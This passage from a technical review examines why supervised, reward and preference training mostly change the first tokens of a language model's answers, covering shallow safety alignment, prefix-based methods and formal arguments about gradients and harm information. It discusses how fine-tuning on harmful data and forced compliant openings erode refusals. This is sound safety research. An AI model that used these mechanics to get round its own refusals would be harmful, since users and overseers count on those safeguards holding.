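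The small model's 32 tokens might instead help by containing a hint about the particular problem. A second experiment by Rocha Filho and colleagues helps to rule this out, at least for Llama. They grouped the large model's own openings into a handful of clusters, picked the opening that earned the highest reward in training, and put it before every answer. According to a published summary of the work, this fixed opening raised Llama-70B's AIME score by 15.2 points, nearly as much as the 16.3 from Prefix-RL. Because the opening is the same for every problem, it can't contain a hint about any of them. With Qwen-7B, however, the fixed opening lowered the MATH-500 score by 8 points. Qwen's best opening evidently depends on the question, and the small model may be contributing more than a choice of format there.

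### When the "prefix" is a third or half of the answer

Two later methods also train on "prefixes", but these are far longer than what Qi's and Lin's groups meant by the first few tokens.

In *Well Begun, Half Done*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took correct and incorrect solutions by DeepSeek reasoning models, kept the first 15% of each, and let the same model continue. Beginnings from incorrect solutions lowered accuracy by up to 27.5 points, and those from correct solutions raised it by up to 20.2. Adding "wait" or "however" after a bad beginning, to prompt the model to reconsider, recovered at most 9.2 points.

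This seems to contradict Ji and colleagues' finding that early tokens from right and wrong solutions do equally well. The discrepancy is mostly due to length. In a reasoning trace of several thousand tokens, the first 15% is hundreds of tokens long and can include a chosen method, some algebra and a mistake. A model that struggles to recover from these is held back by its earlier reasoning as well as its opening words.

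Their training method, PPPO, applies reinforcement learning updates only to the first 15% of each response, widening to 35% as progress stalls. It scores each opening by having the model complete it eight times and counting the correct answers. The second method, BPPO (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026, *BPPO*), updates on the first *n* tokens of two responses per question, the shortest correct one and the shortest incorrect one. It sets *n* to half the average response length. Both methods update the model's own weights, so its predictions for later tokens can also change.

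### How much full training adds

Each of these studies includes some comparison with training on whole responses. The BPPO row below uses a variant that keeps all the sampled responses, which isolates the effect of cutting them short.

| Method and part trained on | Model and test | Before | Beginning only | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix fine-tuning, 32 tokens plus some full solutions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, four benchmarks | 51.4% | 52.6% | 52.6% |
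| Prefix-RL, 32 tokens | Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 67.4% | 74.4% | about 77% |
| PPPO, first 15–35% | Qwen3-8B, five benchmarks | 59.7% | 74.3% | 68.9% |
| BPPO variant, half the average length | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GSM8K | 23.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% |

Prefix-RL is the cleanest of these tests, but it reproduces only part of the gain from full reinforcement learning. According to the summary of the work by Rocha Filho and colleagues, the opening accounts for about 7 of the 10 points that full training gains on Qwen-7B, and full training also did better when a single 1-billion-weight Llama model both wrote the openings and finished the solutions. The missing three points could come from better reasoning later in the solution, or from changes of strategy partway through, which a 32-token opening cannot make. They conclude only that "at least some of the gains" from reinforcement learning come from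 favouring a better strategy.

PPPO differs from DAPO, the refinement of GRPO behind the table's whole-response figure, in two ways. It trains only on the beginning of each response, and it scores each beginning by several continuations. Its lead over DAPO seems to depend on this more accurate scoring, which Sun and colleagues tested separately on Qwen3-4B. With eight continuations the model averaged 69.4%. With a single-sample score it averaged 60.5%, which is below DAPO's 64.4% and almost the same as ordinary GRPO's 60.4%. The result does show that a model can learn a great deal from updates on a third of its tokens or less.

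The BPPO experiments vary how much of the beginning of each response is used for training. Accuracy rises quickly as that portion grows from 5% to 25% of the response, and at around 50% it approaches the accuracy of training on full responses. With the complete method on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, half-length updates gave 75.9% and full-length updates 76.6%. Very short beginnings therefore miss some of the benefit, but the second half of a response adds little. Shortening the updates alone made training only 1.09 times as fast, and most of BPPO's roughly sixfold speedup came from using fewer responses. The jump from 23.6% to 76.6% in the table is so large that it probably includes learning to give answers in the form the checker expects, which would be easy to learn from any part of the response.

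In both refusals and mathematics, an opening can bring out an ability the model already has, which can account for much of what fine-tuning appears to achieve. This evidence can't show that fine-tuning does nothing more. A base model that refuses because someone typed "I apologize, but I cannot" and a chat model that refuses on its own produce similar text on this test, but they could respond very differently once a harmful answer has begun. For reasoning, *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* concludes that the abilities may be less superficial than the findings on style suggest. Experiments that swap individual tokens between base and RL-trained models, at any point in the response, are better suited to finding the part of the gain that an opening can't produce.

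## Why does training on example answers act mostly on the opening?

Changing only the first few predictions may be enough to make a model refuse, but the SFT loss doesn't favour the opening. It has one term per token and weights every token equally.

Training on example answers acts mostly on the opening, most likely because the model can already predict most later tokens, so there is less to correct there. Measurements broadly support this explanation. However, the one formal proof assumes text far more predictable than its authors measured, and it isn't obvious that many small corrections should matter less than a few large ones.

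### How hard the loss pushes on each token

Before a language model produces probabilities, it computes a score called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each by the total, so that they add up to 1. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the derivative of the SFT loss with respect to these logits. If the example's next token is $g$, and the model gives token $v$ a probability of $p_v$, then

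$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbb{1}[v = g]$$

where the last term is 1 for the example's token and 0 for every other token. Training moves against the derivative. It raises the correct token's logit with a strength of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token, and lowers every other logit in proportion to its token's probability. The push on the correct token is 0.95 where the model gave it 5%, and 0.10 where the model gave it 90%.

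Suppose the example answer is "Sorry, I can't help with that". A base model likely to comply might give "Sorry" a probability of 5%, but after "Sorry, I can't help with" it might give "that" a probability of 90%. SFT then pushes more than nine times as hard on the first word as on the last.

SFT changes the model's predictions less where the next token is predictable, for two reasons. It pushes less on a token the model already expects, and, as the earlier two-token calculation showed, even an equal push changes a confident prediction less.

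The optimiser changes logits only through weights that every position shares, so a token's gradient also depends on how strongly those weights affect the logits at its position.

### Measured losses and gradients

When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2's chat version on harmful examples, they also measured the loss and gradient size at each token position. Both were much larger at the first few tokens. We would expect this from the $1 - p$ rule, because the chat model assigned high probability to opening with a refusal, while the examples opened by complying.

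The gradients were also largest at the start for the harmless datasets. Earlier training had made the chat model very likely to begin with stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the database queries and dialogue summaries it was now learning from started directly with the answer. The first tokens were therefore surprising because of the model's earlier training, not because of their position. If every example had begun with "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", the early peak in the gradients should have been much smaller.

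Most of the damage to refusals also came early in this training. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 13.6% after ten gradient steps on the database queries, and only to 14.9% after more than 600. For the summaries, the share was 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% at the end. Qi and colleagues suggest that the large early gradients disrupted the openings of refusals as a side effect. In support of this, they found that limiting how much training could change the first five tokens preserved most refusals while the model still learned its new task.

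In *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?*, Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2026) added stock sentences such as "Certainly! Here's a well-reasoned…" to training examples and fine-tuned three reasoning models with LoRA. "Certainly" had an average loss of 12.60 on mathematics examples, compared with 2.07 for all tokens, and 10.82 on coding examples, compared with 1.80.

They infer that a few such words receive disproportionately strong updates, but their table gives losses, not gradients, and the two don't rise in proportion. A loss has no upper limit, whereas the push on a logit can't exceed 1. A loss of 12.60 means a probability of about three in a million and a push of almost 1. If every token had a loss of 2.07, each would have a probability of 13% and a push of 0.87. A sixfold difference in loss could therefore mean only a 15% difference in push. The true difference is probably larger,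 because losses vary a lot between tokens, but we can't calculate it from average losses.

It's also unclear whether these sentences were openings. Tomar and colleagues describe them as coming at the beginning of responses, but their formula for building the data puts them before the question, which would make them context rather than part of the response. The high loss also wasn't confined to the first word. "Logically", which comes later in the sentence, had a loss of 10.96 on the mathematics examples. Adding a stock sentence to every example had an inconsistent effect on accuracy. The largest model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 65.7% to 72.3%, while the smallest model's fell from 55.0% to 51.7%.

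In long reasoning examples, surprising tokens seem to be spread more widely. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) finds that a minority of tokens have distinctly high losses and provide the main training signal. Words that mark a turn in the reasoning had average losses of 1.53 on examples from DeepSeek-R1 and 1.78 on examples from gpt-oss-120b, well above the average for all tokens. Routine steps such as "3 + 2 = 5" had low losses. A solution can change direction at any point, so SFT on such data should strongly change the model's predictions at many points after the opening.

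### The theorem about predictable continuations

Lyu and colleagues turn the idea that later tokens are easy to predict into a theorem. They start from a property they call autoregressive consistency. A base model has this property on a set of texts if, for every text in the set and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the model gives every actual next token a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$. Their standard example is program code, where syntax often leaves only one sensible continuation. They assume that base models have this property on both refusals and harmful answers, so that once either kind of answer is under way, the model predicts each next token with near certainty.

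The next step is about the softmax function. Let $A_t$ be the matrix of derivatives that shows how each token's probability at position $t$ responds to each logit. When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes to the logits barely matter, so the entries of $A_t$ are small. Lyu and colleagues prove that

$$\|A_t\|_F^2 < 2\varepsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

where the left-hand side is the sum of the squared entries. The proof is short. All the eigenvalues of $A_t$ lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of their squares is no greater than their plain sum. That sum equals 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is less than $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^2$ and so less than $2\varepsilon$.

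They then move from logits to weights. If $C$ is the most that the logits can respond to a unit change in the weights, the derivative of a later prediction with respect to the weights is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. Adding up the later tokens of a response of length $T$ shows that their combined contribution to the SFT gradient is smaller than

$$(T - t_c)\,\frac{C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

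So far this applies only to the first update, when the model is still the base model. Lyu and colleagues extend it by induction. One update hardly alters the later predictions, so the model remains nearly certain of them, with a slightly larger $\varepsilon$. The same bound then applies to the next update. With learning rate $\eta$, training loss $L$ and a limit $B$ on how sharply the predictions can curve as the weights change, the uncertainty after step $k+1$ is at most

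$$\varepsilon_{k+1} = \varepsilon_k + C\sqrt{2\varepsilon_k}\,\eta\,\|\nabla L\| + \tfrac{B}{2}\,\eta^2\,\|\nabla L\|^2$$

If the steps are small enough, the later predictions end up within any chosen tolerance of the base model's. Lyu and colleagues conclude that training changes the early tokens and the model then continues as it would have before.

### How much the theorem establishes

The theorem assumes the model is nearly certain of each later token, but the average probability they measured for those tokens was only around 0.5. The matrix norm $\|A_t\|_F$ can't exceed 0.5 for any distribution, and the softmax bound, $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, drops below 0.5 only when $\varepsilon$ is less than 0.125. The bound therefore rules out nothing unless the model gives the next token a probability above 87.5%. Some later tokens surely exceed that threshold, but the theorem requires all of them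 to.

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would do equally well, and say the measurement supports a softer version of their assumption. This is a fair defence of the claim that a model keeps refusing once it has started. But SFT rewards exact tokens. If the model divides its probability equally between "request" and "question", and the example has "request", the push is 0.5 even though the meaning hardly differs. Later training would then still change the model's wording but have little effect on whether it refuses.

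An average probability of 0.5 also means an average push of 0.5. Since no push can exceed 1, a token in the opening gets at most twice the push of an average later token in this data. That difference is too small on its own to explain a very sharp early peak.

The definition also doesn't fix where $t_c$ falls. It could be the fifth token or the hundredth, or it could lie beyond the end of a finite response, which would make the condition trivially true. The theorem implies that training should be shallow relative to $t_c$, but the evidence that the opening is only a few tokens long comes from the measurements.

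The theorem's cap on training is a less obvious limitation. The condition on the learning rate limits how far the weights can move in total, and any smooth model changes little if its weights hardly move. Suppose the base model gives every later token a probability of at least 99%, and we allow the later distributions to move by 0.1. If the opening's logits were no more sensitive to the weights than the theorem allows later ones to be, the same cap would stop any first token's probability from changing by more than about 16 percentage points. Training that takes "Sorry" from 5% to 95% would then break the cap. The theorem can cover such training only if the opening's logits are more than five times as sensitive as the limit for later ones, and Lyu and colleagues don't show that they are.

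They also acknowledge that they take the large early change as given and study only the later positions. Their proof uses plain gradient descent, but their experiments use AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by a running estimate of its recent gradient size. A weight that receives only small gradients can therefore still move at a normal speed under AdamW.

These are weaknesses of the proof more than of the idea. When text is nearly certain, the mechanism is stronger than the theorem's bound implies. At a probability of 99%, the norm of $A_t$ is at most 0.02, while the bound gives 0.14. For ordinary refusals, the theorem is better read as describing how shallow adaptation could arise than as proving that it must.

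### Do the small later pushes add up?

Small pushes at many later tokens can add up to more than large pushes at a few opening tokens. If five opening tokens each have a push of 0.95 and 200 later tokens each have a push of 0.10, the opening pushes total 4.75 and the later ones total 20. If the later pushes are 0.50 each, as Lyu and colleagues' probabilities imply, they total 100.

Their bound doesn't rule this out, because it grows with the number of later tokens. If we leave out the constant $C$, the bound guarantees a total below 4.75 for 200 later tokens only if the model gives each one a probability above about 99.97%.

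Simple sums would be the right comparison if every token pushed the weights in the same direction. Gradients are vectors, however, and vectors in different directions partly cancel. If the directions are unrelated, the total grows only with the square root of the number of tokens:

| | 5 opening tokens, push 0.95 | 200 later tokens, push 0.10 | 200 later tokens, push 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 4.75 | 20 | 100 |
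| Unrelated directions | 2.1 | 1.4 | 7.1 |

So cancellation within one answer is enough to make training act more on the opening than on later tokens if the model gives each later token a probability of 90%, but not if it gives each 50%.

Cancellation between answers could explain the rest of the effect. The optimiser averages gradients over many examples, and refusals tend to begin alike, as they do in Llama-2's chat version. If the training examples are similarly uniform, their opening tokens push the weights in the same direction, while their later tokens, which deal with lock-picking in one answer and tax fraud in another, push in different directions. Averaging over 64 examples would leave a shared opening push at full strength and divide unrelated later pushes by eight, which reduces the 7.1 in the table to 0.9. Some later pushes would survive because refusals also share standard remarks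 about ethics and offers of other help.

This seems the most plausible way to defend the argument from predictability, but the evidence for it is indirect. *LESS* (2024), a method for selecting training examples, reports that the gradient of an example, averaged over its tokens, tends to be smaller for longer answers. If every token's gradient had the same size and direction, the average wouldn't depend on length. Either the extra tokens in long answers have smaller gradients, or the gradients partly cancel. We can't tell which from this result, nor can we conclude that the later tokens' total contribution is small, because the sum can keep growing while the average falls.

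Qi and colleagues' gradient curves can't settle the matter because they average the size of the gradient at each position, which discards its direction. To get the missing measurement, one would add up the gradients from the first five tokens of every example, separately add up those from all the other tokens, and compare the sizes of the two totals.

The balance should also shift toward later tokens during training. Once the probability of "Sorry" has risen from 5% to 95%, the push on it is only 0.05, compared with 0.10 for a later token at 90%. The opening gets most of its training in the first few steps, and a growing share of the remaining signal then comes from later tokens. Stopping early should therefore give a shallower change than training for a long time on the same data.

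### Text that the examples don't contain

"Later tokens" can mean the end of a refusal or the middle of a harmful answer. When the SFT examples are refusals, the loss includes terms for late tokens in refusals, however small their gradients, but none for what the model should predict after "Sure, here is how to do it". Training can change those predictions only indirectly, through shared weights.

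The divergence curves for refusals came from harmful answers, so the low divergence at later tokens may come more from gaps in the training data than from small values of $1 - p$. Qi and colleagues give this explanation for SFT. People write the example answers, and nobody naturally writes one that starts giving bomb-making instructions and then refuses.

Lyu and colleagues' argument still partly applies to harmful text, because a confident prediction is hard to shift whichever examples cause the update. But the absence of examples is the simpler explanation, and Qi and colleagues' extra training on interrupted harmful answers supports it. In half of those examples, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The refusal's first word has a low probability at that point, because the model gives a high probability to continuing the harmful answer, so training pushes the word's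 probability up strongly. The resulting higher divergence shows that SFT can change later predictions when the examples contain improbable tokens there.

### Does the training signal decay with position?

Bach and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call signal decay. They argue that SFT trains later positions less effectively because the model produces text one token at a time, and they give two mechanisms. First, later predictions depend on more preceding text, which dilutes the gradient as it passes back through attention. Second, an early token is context for everything after it, so the model's processing of that token receives gradients from more loss terms than its processing of a late token does.

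The dilution argument is hard to reconcile with how transformers work. Attention connects each position directly to every earlier one, and the gradient from any position passes back through the same number of layers. The prompt also gives the first response token plenty of context. With a 200-token prompt, the first response token has 200 tokens of context and the twentieth has 219. That increase of less than 10% seems unlikely to explain the steep fall in divergence that Bach and colleagues measured over roughly the first twenty tokens.

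*AlphaToken* (2026) derives the asymmetry between early and late tokens by separating a token's two roles. Each token is a label that contributes its own loss, and it is also context that affects every later loss through its hidden state, the vector the network computes at that position. The gradient for a token at position $t$ is therefore its own term plus one contribution from each later token, so the first token of a long answer has the most contributions.

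However, those extra contributions come from the losses at later tokens, and they change how the model processes an early token so that it predicts later ones better. If anything, this can help SFT improve later predictions, so it doesn't explain why they change less. By the same reasoning, the prompt should receive more of these contributions than any part of the response, because it comes first.

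Bach and colleagues define a measure of signal decay, the size of the gradient from the loss term at position $t$, but the published paper gives no values for it. The measure also includes only the token's own loss term, so it wouldn't detect the second mechanism. Their remedies push later predictions further from the base model's and make the model much harder to attack, but they could work equally well if those predictions had stayed the same for some other reason.

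### Weighting a change by the chance of reaching it

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, ask how much a small change at one position affects the model's behaviour overall. They define an alignment score $S$, the probability that the model's response is acceptable by some standard, such as being safe. For one prompt $x$, a small change $\Delta\pi$ in the next-token probabilities changes the score by approximately

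$$\Delta S \approx \sum_t \sum_{y_{<t}} \pi(y_{<t} \mid x) \sum_v q(v)\, \Delta\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $q(v)$ is the probability that the response will end up acceptable if the next token is $v$. The factor $\pi(y_{<t} \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes the preceding text, so a change after text that the model almost never writes has almost no effect on the score.

Huang and colleagues connect this to shallow alignment by noting that earlier tokens typically have a larger weight, because fewer probabilities are multiplied together to reach them. That is true of any single text, but a later position has many more possible texts before it. The probabilities of all the texts that could precede a position add up to 1, whatever the position, so the weight doesn't favour the opening overall. Huang and colleagues' own reformulation shows this by turning the weighted sum into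 a plain average over responses the model samples.

In the earlier example with two openings, the base model begins with "Sure" 90% of the time. It refuses 5% of the time after "Sure" and 95% of the time after "Sorry". Moving 10 percentage points of probability from "Sure" to "Sorry" raises the overall refusal rate by 9 points. Making the model refuse 10 points more often after "Sure" also raises it by 9 points, because the model usually starts that way. Once tuning has reduced "Sure" to 1%, the same 10-point increase in refusals after "Sure" adds only 0.1 points.

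A second factor in their analysis does favour the opening. When they rewrite the formula in terms of logits, each position also includes the probability that the response will turn out acceptable multiplied by the probability that it won't. This product is largest when the two outcomes are equally likely and zero when the outcome is certain. In the example, it is 0.14 × 0.86, or 0.12, before the first token, and about 0.05 after either opening. Averaged over the model's own responses, it can never increase as the response goes on, and it reaches zero at the harm horizon. This matters more for training on rewards.

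But SFT doesn't maximise $S$. It reduces the loss on fixed example text, and the size of its update for each token depends on $1 - p$, whether or not the token affects the outcome. So the decomposition explains why changing the opening affects behaviour so much, but not why SFT changes the opening most.

Huang and colleagues link the score to SFT through a kernel, which describes how much a push at one position of a training example moves the logits at each position of another response. Computing this kernel would show whether later pushes add up or cancel, but it is too large to compute for a full-size language model. The researchers present their experiments as a check for consistency with the theory, not as a measurement of its terms.

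### Telling the explanations apart

The two explanations differ most clearly on a surprising token late in a response. SFT should change the prediction there about as strongly as at the start if predictability is what matters, but less strongly if the signal decays with position. Qi and colleagues' results with interrupted harmful answers support the predictability explanation, as do the high losses at turning points in long reasoning examples. Neither is a controlled test, which would place the same surprising token at different positions and measure the gradient.

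Another way to distinguish the two explanations would be to add 500 tokens of irrelevant text before the question, which gives every response token more context. If longer context dilutes gradients, the gradient at the opening should shrink, whereas the $1 - p$ rule implies little change as long as the model's predictions stay the same.

If the pushes on later tokens cancel between examples, varied refusals should produce a weaker early peak than identical ones. Huang and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of refusals, ranging from a single fixed template to a mixture of styles. Models trained on more uniform refusals reached lower safety rates and lost their safety faster in later training, even when that training used only ordinary instructions. But Huang and colleagues recorded how often each model was safe, not which tokens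 had changed. Comparing the trained models with their base models token by token would show whether uniform openings make the change so shallow.

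## Why does training on rewards and preferences act on the opening too?

In supervised fine-tuning, the example supplies a correct token for every position. A reward is one number for the whole response, and the training algorithm has to divide the credit for it among the tokens. If the first few tokens mostly determine whether a response will be harmful, later tokens can receive little credit or blame, so training tends to change them less.

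Young (2026) makes this argument precise in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* The mathematics holds for idealised training on a model's own responses. How much it explains about real models depends on how early in a response the outcome is settled, and the paper contains no experiments. The closest measurements are of general answer quality, and they suggest that it is settled in the first half of a response more than in the first few tokens.

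### Spreading one reward over many tokens

REINFORCE, the simplest method of this kind, samples a response $y$ from the model and scores it. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, it then moves the weights in the direction

$$(R(x,y) - b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $R$ is the reward and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward for that prompt. If the response scores above the baseline, every token in it becomes more likely, including those that had nothing to do with the score. GRPO likewise gives all the tokens in a response the same credit. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, DeepSeek-R1's answers to the AIME 2025 competition average about 23,000 tokens, so one reward has to cover all of them.

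Credit given to tokens that don't affect the score cancels out over many samples. Suppose the model sometimes writes "first" and sometimes "firstly", with no effect on the score. Responses with either word then score equally well on average, so training does not consistently favour either. Training consistently pushes the model towards one token over another only when the choice changes the expected score.

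### Expected harm and harm information

Young assumes a score, $\text{Harm}(y)$, between 0 and 1 for each complete response. After $t$ tokens, the expected harm is

$$h_t = \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y) \mid y_1, \dots, y_t]$$

with the rest of the response sampled from the model itself. This sequence is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. A token can raise or lower the expected harm, but the possible changes average to zero. Young defines the harm information at position $t$ as the average squared change:

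$$I_t = \mathbb{E}\left[(h_t - h_{t-1})^2\right]$$

Changes at different positions are uncorrelated, so the harm information across all positions adds up to the variance of the harm score. If every response is either harmful or harmless, this total can't exceed 0.25, however long the responses are.

Take a model that opens with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10%, and treat the rest of the response as one step. "Sorry" always leads to a harmless answer. In one version of the example "Sure" always leads to a harmful answer, and in the other it still turns harmless 20% of the time:

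| | "Sure" is always harmful | "Sure" turns harmless 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm before the response | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Expected harm after "Sure" | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Expected harm after "Sorry" | 0 | 0 |
| Harm information at the opening, $I_1$ | 0.09 | 0.0576 |
| Harm information at the later step, $I_2$ | 0 | 0.144 |

When one in five responses that open with "Sure" turns out harmless, the later step carries 71% of the information about whether the response is harmful. Its share is still about 39% when the opening is much more decisive, as in this report's first example, where the base model complied 95% of the time after "Sure" and 5% after "Sorry".

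### Why settled outcomes produce no gradient

Young's main theorem gives the gradient of the expected harm as

$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\left[\operatorname{Cov}\left(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

The second term in the covariance is the direction of weight change that makes token $y_t$ more likely. The covariance measures whether the tokens that raise expected harm share such a direction.

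To prove this, Young writes the final harm as the harm expected at the start plus the change in expected harm at each position. Changes before position $t$ are already fixed when the model picks token $t$, and changes after it average to zero whichever token the model picks, so only the change at $t$ contributes to that token's gradient.

We can check this on the example by giving each step its own logit for the option that leads to harm. If a response that opens with "Sure" is always harmful, the gradient is 0.09 at the opening and zero afterwards. If the response can still turn harmless, the gradient is 0.072 at the opening and 0.144 at the later step, so training initially pushes twice as hard on the later step.

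The harm horizon is the smallest number of opening tokens needed to determine the harm score completely. Young proves that positions beyond it carry no harm information and contribute nothing to the gradient.

The exact result can hardly ever apply to a short opening, because a softmax gives every token some probability, so a model can follow "Sure" with a refusal or "Sorry" with instructions. The exact horizon is short only if the scorer ignores the rest of the response. Young also proves a more realistic but weaker approximate version, in which the squared size of the gradient at position $t$ is at most the harm information $I_t$ times a constant for how sensitive the predictions are to the weights. If harm information falls by a factor of 100, the limit on the size of the gradient falls only by a factor of 10.

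### Where training ends up

Young then considers a model that has finished training on the objective

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{tuned}} \parallel \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight harm has against drift from the base model. For small $\lambda$, the divergence at position $t$ is of order $\lambda^2 I_t$. This is an upper bound. It implies that positions with almost no harm information stay close to the base model, but not that positions with a lot of it must change.

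Requiring $\lambda$ to be small is a serious restriction. If the model can produce any distribution, the leading term is $\lambda^2 I_t/2$, which at $\lambda = 1$ sums to at most 0.125 nats over the whole response. Turning a compliant model into one that nearly always refuses takes much more than that.

Fortunately, we can solve the unrestricted problem exactly. The best distribution multiplies the base probability of each response by $e^{-\lambda\,\text{Harm}(y)}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the opening settles the harm score, this factor is the same for every continuation of a given opening. The continuations therefore keep exactly their base-model probabilities, however large $\lambda$ is. With $\lambda = 5$, the two versions of the example end up very differently:

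| After training with $\lambda = 5$ | "Sure" is always harmful | "Sure" turns harmless 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that open with "Sure" | 5.7% | 64.9% |
| Harmful responses | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| Divergence at the opening (nats) | 1.96 | 0.23 |
| Divergence at the later step (nats) | 0 | 0.94 |

In the second version, the model still opens with "Sure" about two thirds of the time, but then nearly always switches to harmless text. This requires less divergence from the base model than changing the opening, because the base model already made that switch fairly often. The same objective can therefore produce a shallow or a deep change, depending on what the base model does after a bad opening.

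### Shared weights and the model's own responses

The bound on the final divergence assumes that each position has its own parameters, but a transformer uses the same weights at every position. Young drops this assumption in an appendix. Training the opening can then change later predictions as a side effect, but beyond the harm horizon the change is uncorrelated with expected harm.

Young infers that a safety-trained model may differ from its base model late in a response without being more likely to return to refusing after harmful text. This is testable, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. Once the earlier tokens have settled how harmful a response is, later tokens can't affect the harm, so any change in the model's predictions for them is uncorrelated with it. The theorem is therefore consistent with either a large rise in the probability of "Sorry" or no rise.

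The gradient formula also requires responses sampled from the current model. Once training has made "Sure" rare, few samples provide any signal about how to continue after it, even if the outcome from that point is still very uncertain.

This makes the divergence curves for refusals a poor test of the theory, although Young presents the theory as explaining them. Qi, Panda and colleagues measured the curves on harmful answers from another model, so divergence could be low late in the text because such answers are rare in training, rather than because the outcome is already settled. The curves also compare chat models with pre-trained models, so they include the effects of SFT, while the penalty in RLHF usually measures drift from the SFT model.

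### How early are outcomes settled?

The experiments with supplied openings give a rough answer for refusals. Based on untuned Llama-2's rates of harmful answers, the average remaining variance for a prompt is at most 0.22 with no opening, 0.14 after "I cannot" and 0.02 after "I apologize, but I cannot". The longer refusal nearly settles the outcome, but the shorter one may not. The Llama-2 experiment used only refusing openings, so it doesn't show how often an untuned model refuses after "Sure".

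In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the closest measurement to $h_t$ for the quality of ordinary answers. They cut 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses at many lengths, had a model complete each beginning several times, and scored the results with a reward model. The average gap in quality appeared early, grew as the beginnings got longer, and then levelled off. The curve has the shape Young's theory requires, though it measures general quality rather than harm.

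Other studies score the unfinished text directly, with conflicting results. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found a correlation of 0.81 between the reward for the first 100 tokens and the reward for the full response, although some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two rewards were identical. *TreeBoN* (2024) found almost no correlation between the reward at one third of a response and the final reward. Its reward model had been trained only on complete responses, so its score for a fragment may be a poor predictor of how the response will turn out.

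In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) removes much of this problem by training a reward model to predict the final score at every token. Given only the first half of each response, the largest model picked the preferred one 88.9% of the time, compared with 93.6% given the full text. An ordinary reward model of the same size picked correctly from the first halves 60.1% of the time. The first half therefore contains most of the information needed to choose between two responses, but it can be hundreds of tokens long, so this result doesn't show how much the first few tokens contain.

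### Training on truncated preference data

If later tokens add little information about which response is better, removing them from the training data should do little damage. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, tested this by keeping only the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of the tokens in both the preferred and the rejected responses. They trained reward models based on Google's Gemma-2B on the shortened pairs and evaluated them on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better response. They also used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one of the datasets, with GPT-4o comparing its answers with a baseline model's. The win rates below are adjusted for length:

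| Training data | Full | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| Reward model, UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| Reward model, RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| Reward model, SHP (written by people) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |
| DPO win rate, Skywork | 24.9% | 25.2% | 24.9% | 23.5% | 21.1% |

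Removing half of every response did almost no harm, and on RLHFlow it helped. The SHP results suggest that the early signal isn't just a by-product of how language models write. But with only a quarter of each response, DPO didn't improve on the 21.5% the model had scored before training. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the first few tokens hold nearly all the signal.

The totals also combine losses with gains. For the Skywork reward model, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% with full responses to 70.4% with 40% of the tokens, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. Qi, Qiu and colleagues cut each response to a fraction of its own length, so the longer response in a pair stayed longer, and a model could still learn a preference for length from the shortened data. They warn that training on truncated data may improve benchmark scores while moving models further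 from what people value.

Xiao and colleagues' method avoids the problem with length by cutting the longer response to the length of the shorter one. With this change, DPO raised a Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.9% to 24.7%. The win rate of an already instruction-tuned Llama-3 model rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but its score on a harder benchmark fell from 36.3% to 29.1%. Some of the gain may come from removing the incentive to write longer answers rather than from focusing more on the opening.

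*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the whole response but multiplies the DPO term for token $t$ by $\gamma^t$. The best value of $\gamma$ was 0.98, which halves the weight about every 34 tokens. Values above 1, which favour later tokens, did worse than ordinary DPO. This too suggests that the useful signal comes early, though it is spread over dozens of tokens.

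Reward training on a model's own samples is closer to Young's setting. Zhao, Song and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model on competition mathematics with 16 samples per problem. Updating only the first half of the average response length gave 46.4% accuracy, against 46.0% for full updates. They didn't try updating only the second half, so it may still contain useful signal. Correctness can also depend on a step late in the solution, which fits the scattered later changes that *Sparse but Critical* found under RLVR.

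### How this differs from training on examples

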